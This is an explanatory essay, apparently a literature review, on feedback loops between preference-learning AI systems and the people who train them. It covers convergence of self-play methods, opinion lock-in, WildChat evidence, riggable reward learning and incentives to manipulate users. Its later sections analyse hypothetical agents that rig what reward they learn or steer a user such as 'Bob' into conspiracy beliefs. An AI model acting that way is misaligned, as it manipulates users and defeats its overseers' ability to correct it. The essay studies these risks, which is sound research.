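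Optimistic updates avoid that drawback by extrapolating the win rates to the next round. The learner uses twice the latest win rates minus the previous ones, in place of the latest alone. For rock-paper-scissors with a small β, the plain update multiplies the squared deviation by 1 + a²β²/3 each round, and the optimistic update multiplies it by about 1 − a²β²/3, so the policy spirals inwards. According to *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), the language-model method INPO uses standard mirror descent, the family that includes the plain update, and its successor ONPO uses the optimistic version. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* modifies an optimistic method so that the latest policy's error falls as (ln d)/T after T rounds with d answers.

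These guarantees don't necessarily apply to the versions that people run. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). The exact algorithm performs the self-play update with a fully refreshed reference, and its average policy converges to the Nash equilibrium. The practical version approximates that update with DPO on selected pairs and keeps a single model, so, as Tsai and colleagues say, it doesn't have the same guarantees.

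It still raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% over three rounds. This is good evidence of short-term improvement on that benchmark, though GPT-4o was both teacher and judge and each result comes from one run. Three rounds are too few to reveal a slow cycle. The runs also mixed in comparisons from earlier rounds, which may stabilize training but isn't part of the exact algorithm.

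### Several learners at once

When several systems learn from the same people, each one's updates can change the data that the others receive. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several learners who predict an outcome that their predictions jointly influence. Under suitable conditions, all of them converge to a stable and optimal point. If they update too aggressively, their predictions can instead become chaotic, never settling into a repeating pattern and varying greatly with tiny differences in where they start.

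Their learners predict a shared outcome and don't train on preferences, so the result shows only that chaos is possible in a related kind of loop. If the result carries over to preference learning, a developer could choose a step size that is stable when its model trains alone and still see instability once competitors start retraining on the same users.

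## What if the people giving feedback change too?

Someone who talks to an assistant every day may gradually adopt its views while the developer retrains it on that person's choices. In the anchored example, the system influenced people's answers but not their values. If their values change too, the system's estimate can end up matching them perfectly as a result of the people changing rather than the system learning.

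### Who moves towards whom

Let x be the system's estimate of some view, and y the view people actually hold. The system moves towards people at rate a, and people move towards the system at rate b:

rate of change of x = a × (y − x)

rate of change of y = b × (x − y)

Multiply the equation for x by b and the equation for y by a, then add them. The right-hand sides cancel, so b × x + a × y never changes. Meanwhile the gap between x and y shrinks at rate a + b, so the two always meet, at

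(b × starting x + a × starting y) / (a + b)

Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and people's view starts at 1. If the estimate moves toward their view at rate a = 0.9 and their view moves toward the estimate at rate b = 0.1, they meet at 0.9. If the rates are swapped, they meet at 0.1. The estimate matches people's final view exactly in both cases, so a developer who compared the two only at the end couldn't tell whether the system had mostly learned people's view or mostly changed it.

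Every point of agreement is an equilibrium, but none of them is stable in the strict sense. If some event moves both x and y to 0.7, they stay there. Noise in the feedback has the same effect on a smaller scale. With a = 0.9, b = 0.1, a step size of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the meeting point typically moves by about 0.45 over 10,000 comparisons. If the steps shrink so that their squares have a finite sum, the meeting point eventually settles, but its final position depends partly on the noise.

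Suppose people also have a source of opinion that doesn't depend on the system, such as their own experience. It pulls y towards a value p at rate k, which adds k × (p − y) to the equation for y. At an equilibrium, x must equal y, and then y must equal p, so the only equilibrium is x = y = p, and it is stable. But a weak pull can take a long time to work. With p = 1, k = 0.01, a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, x and y meet near 0.1 within about five units of time, then take about 700 more to cover half the distance back to 1.

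This recovery also depends on the system having no bias of its own. If something pulls the estimate towards 0 at the same weak rate of 0.01, people's view settles at 0.90 when a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, but at 0.11 when a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which the AI's bias is fixed and only people's opinions change.

Nobody has measured these rates over months of use, but a debate experiment gives some idea of what happens within one conversation. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 American adults and gave each of them one of 50 controversial topics. Some debated their topic with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, with the model instructed to argue against their position, while a control group read an opposing statement. On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed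 by 0.87 points on average after a debate and by 0.75 after reading the statement. The model's stance changed by 1.19 points, or by 1.48 if it had personal information about the participant.

So the model moved more than the people did. But its parameters never changed, so the experiment doesn't show how fast retraining would move it. A ten-minute debate is also weak evidence about the effects of a year of daily use.

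### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this loop can lock a whole population into a false belief. In their formal model, one AI and N − 1 users all estimate the same unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a noisy measurement that is right on average, and then the AI and the users exchange beliefs. Each belief has a precision (one divided by its variance), which represents confidence. The AI multiplies each user's precision by a trust weight λ₁ and adds the result to its own. Each user does the same with the AI's precision, using a weight λ₂. The new beliefs are averages weighted by these precisions.

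The users' mistake is to treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, when it already contains their own earlier beliefs. Their confidence travels to the AI and back, and each round trip multiplies it by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially, while the precision of the real measurements grows only in proportion to time. New measurements get less and less weight, and the beliefs stop moving. In the two-variable model, this would be like k fading away before it could correct the estimate. Qiu and colleagues prove that the final beliefs then have zero probability of being exactly right, and that they converge to the truth if the product is 1 or less. With 100 users, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. (As printed, the theorem refers to each agent's average of its own measurements, which always converges to the truth. The proof is about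 the combined beliefs.)

In the theorem, "false" means only "not exactly right", so the size of the error matters. With 100 users, equal trust weights and a product of 1.1, the equations put the typical error in the AI's final belief at about 2% of the error in a single measurement. With weights of 0.2, which make the product 4, it is still under 10%. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a large population with honest, independent evidence to lock in a badly wrong belief.

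I worry more about cases where the early evidence misleads everyone in the same way, or where the truth changes. At a product of 1.1, a measurement's weight halves with every 15 rounds that pass before it arrives, so a discovery made after 200 rounds would have almost no effect.

The trust condition may also be harder to meet than it looks. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI does the same by averaging its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂, so lock-in requires users to trust the AI's belief more than their own.

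### Simulated populations

The team also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority saw beliefs from the group and gave its own, and the agents updated theirs. Another model rated every belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Across eight runs of 200 rounds, diversity fell and the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9.

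These simulations show that lock-in can happen among language models, but the instructions made it likely. The authority had to choose one of the existing beliefs. The agents had to take an unambiguous stance and were told that the authority had expertise. They received no new evidence, so nothing acted as the independent pull. Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should add this.

The convergence may also reflect the language model's own biases, which could lead a group of agents to converge without any feedback loop. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) fitted classical models of opinion change to groups of language models and found that adding a bias term improved predictions more than any other mechanism it considered. Llama 3.1 followed its own bias almost entirely, while Qwen3 responded most to its neighbours. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in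 Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that biases from training can lead simulated discussions to different outcomes from human ones.

### Chat logs around GPT releases

The evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a year of conversations on a public site that gave access to ChatGPT models. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion, and tested two predictions.

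One prediction was that diversity would fall over time. On the main measure, it fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The other prediction was that the trend would turn downwards when the site switched to a new version of a model. This happened at all three switches in the data. The result was broadly consistent across measures of diversity for two of them, but several alternative measures showed no clear change for the third, which was the switch to the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5.

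The team also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for time, language and other factors. All six measures fell after version updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

A sudden change at a version switch is fair evidence that the new version affected what people wrote. It is much weaker evidence for the loop, because versions differ in many ways besides having newer human data, and the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI trained them on. Users' messages also include replies to the model, so if a new version gave narrower answers, the follow-up questions could become narrower without anyone's values changing. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred. They propose randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's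 answers.

There seems to be no direct replication yet. The closest work is *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), an independent analysis of how people phrase their requests in WildChat. Each user settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five sessions, but different users did not become more alike. When 246 people switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again.

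This is some evidence against the idea that using the same model makes everyone converge, and it shows that a new model can weaken habits. But someone can keep the same phrasing while changing their politics, so the evidence doesn't refute the claim about values.

### When an agent can choose what it learns

In all these models, the system's influence on people is a side effect. An agent that acts while it is still learning its reward can also choose actions because of their effect on what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give exact definitions for this problem. A learning process, in their terms, assigns a probability to each possible reward function after any complete history of actions and observations. The agent also has prior probabilities for the environments it might be in. The process is:

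- *uninfluenceable* if there is a fixed rule giving the probability of each reward function in each environment, and the process's probabilities after any history are the average of that rule over the environments, weighted by how likely the history makes them;
- *unriggable* if, from any point in any history, the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows;
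- *riggable* if it is not unriggable.

Informally, an uninfluenceable process discovers a fact about the world. Every such process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker's reward function pays 10 and the doctor's pays 1. The same process can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

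| The parents' answers | "Banker" if the child asks the mother | "Banker" if the child asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree, either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Independent, either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 100% | 0% | riggable |

If the parents answer independently, they may disagree. The goal then depends on which parent the child chooses, not on any fact about the world. But the child can't predict the answers, so can't favour either goal on average.

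Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the reward so that it gets the reward if its side loses. White is the rewarded side half the time either way, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that reverses the reward only has to lose, which is much easier than winning.

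### Giving up reward with certainty

An agent with a riggable learning process can choose an action that is worse than another under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother loses 1 point under both reward functions. If the child asks the mother, the child learns the banker's reward function and scores 10 − 1 = 9. If the child asks the father, the child learns the doctor's and scores 1. The child therefore asks the mother, even though asking the father scores higher under both the banker's reward function (10 rather than 9) and the doctor's (1 rather than 0).

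Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy do it. A relabelling here swaps each reward function for another, one for one, while preserving weighted averages. So the best policy under a riggable process doesn't always sacrifice reward. Without the penalty of 1, for instance, the child loses nothing by asking the mother.

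In a small simulated grid, an agent also avoided learning. It could predict that both parents would answer "doctor" if asked. But until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the banker and doctor goals, so it went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 on this mixed reward and −0.1 on the doctor's reward function.

The proposed remedy is counterfactual learning. The designer fixes a default policy in advance, and the agent pursues the reward function it *would have* learned by following that policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written. In the grid, the counterfactual agent went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

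This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designer has to settle in advance what counts as asking and which default to use. If people can modify the process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to give up the ability to correct it later. The remedy also excludes good reasons for changing one's mind that people discover only by working with the system.

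### Steering and drift

In the two-variable model, the system's update depends only on the difference between its estimate and people's current view. When the two match, both stop changing. But an agent that benefits from changing people's views may start trying to do so at that point, if another view would be easier to satisfy.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines the incentive to influence people by comparison with a policy of doing nothing. A policy influences people if their preferences develop differently than they would have under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences people.

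In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one and scores it −100, but seeing it changes him, and he scores each later one +100. If the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, converting him produces a higher total once the system plans at least three steps ahead. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of problems that changing someone is optimal over a long enough planning horizon if it allows a higher average score in the long run.

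A short horizon isn't a complete solution, because some ways of influencing people increase reward immediately. Clickbait raises engagement today but erodes trust later, so a system needs a longer horizon to account for the lost trust.

Gauthier and colleagues showed that standard RLHF leaves out the policy's effect on later reward models. Repeated retraining can therefore cause drift even when the policy has no incentive to influence the people giving feedback. That incentive is more likely when developers train a model on whole conversations, because an early message can change how the user judges later ones.

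To tell drift from steering, a researcher could study groups of users who start with different views, each already matched by the system. Drift alone would leave each group roughly where it began, while steering would move all the groups towards whichever view is easiest to satisfy. A fixed bias in the system could also move all the groups in one direction, so the researcher would have to change which view is easiest to satisfy and check whether the direction changes too.

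### Which preferences are the true ones?

If people's view starts at 1 and meets the system's estimate at 0.1, the estimate is wrong by 0.9 according to what people wanted at first, and exactly right according to what they want now. Whether this equilibrium is spurious depends on which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a serious weakness in each:

| What counts | Main weakness |
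|---|---|
| Preferences before the system acts | Can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| Preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Preferences at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Preferences people would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on them |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | May permit little beyond inaction |
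| Preferences at each moment, looking one step ahead | Limits what the system can do and still allows clickbait |
| One privileged set, such as what people would want if better informed | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set, each at least as satisfied as under inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Current methods already apply one or another of these standards, usually implicitly. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximise total engagement to the moment-by-moment standard. They see ordinary RLHF as closer to the final-preference standard, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

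Satisfying people's initial preferences can change them, even if the system ignores their later preferences and so seems to have no reason to influence them. Initial preferences are therefore a less safe choice than they look. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

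Later preferences have the opposite problem. The influence in question caused Bob to approve of conspiracy theories, so his approval can't show that the influence was acceptable. But a person who learns statistics and stops trusting anecdotes also approves of the change afterwards, and most people would regard that approval as good evidence that the change was acceptable.

Informed preferences seem to separate these cases, since Bob learns something true from statistics and presumably doesn't from the conspiracy theories. But informed preferences are hard to observe. Someone has to decide which information to provide and who should present it, and people who know the same facts can still want different things.

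Some influence may be worth allowing because people often seek it. Students want teachers to change how they think, and therapy patients may want to stop endorsing their harmful habits of thought. A therapy chatbot that served only a patient's initial preferences could reinforce those habits. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical example can describe either manipulation or welcome help, depending on the story attached to it. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics alone which influence is legitimate.

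One possibility is to ask people beforehand what kinds of influence they would accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest this as an extension to their framework, which can't express such preferences directly. The extension would distinguish a student who signs up for a course from Bob, who never agreed to anything. But people can't always judge a change in advance, and influence can also change what kinds of influence they accept.
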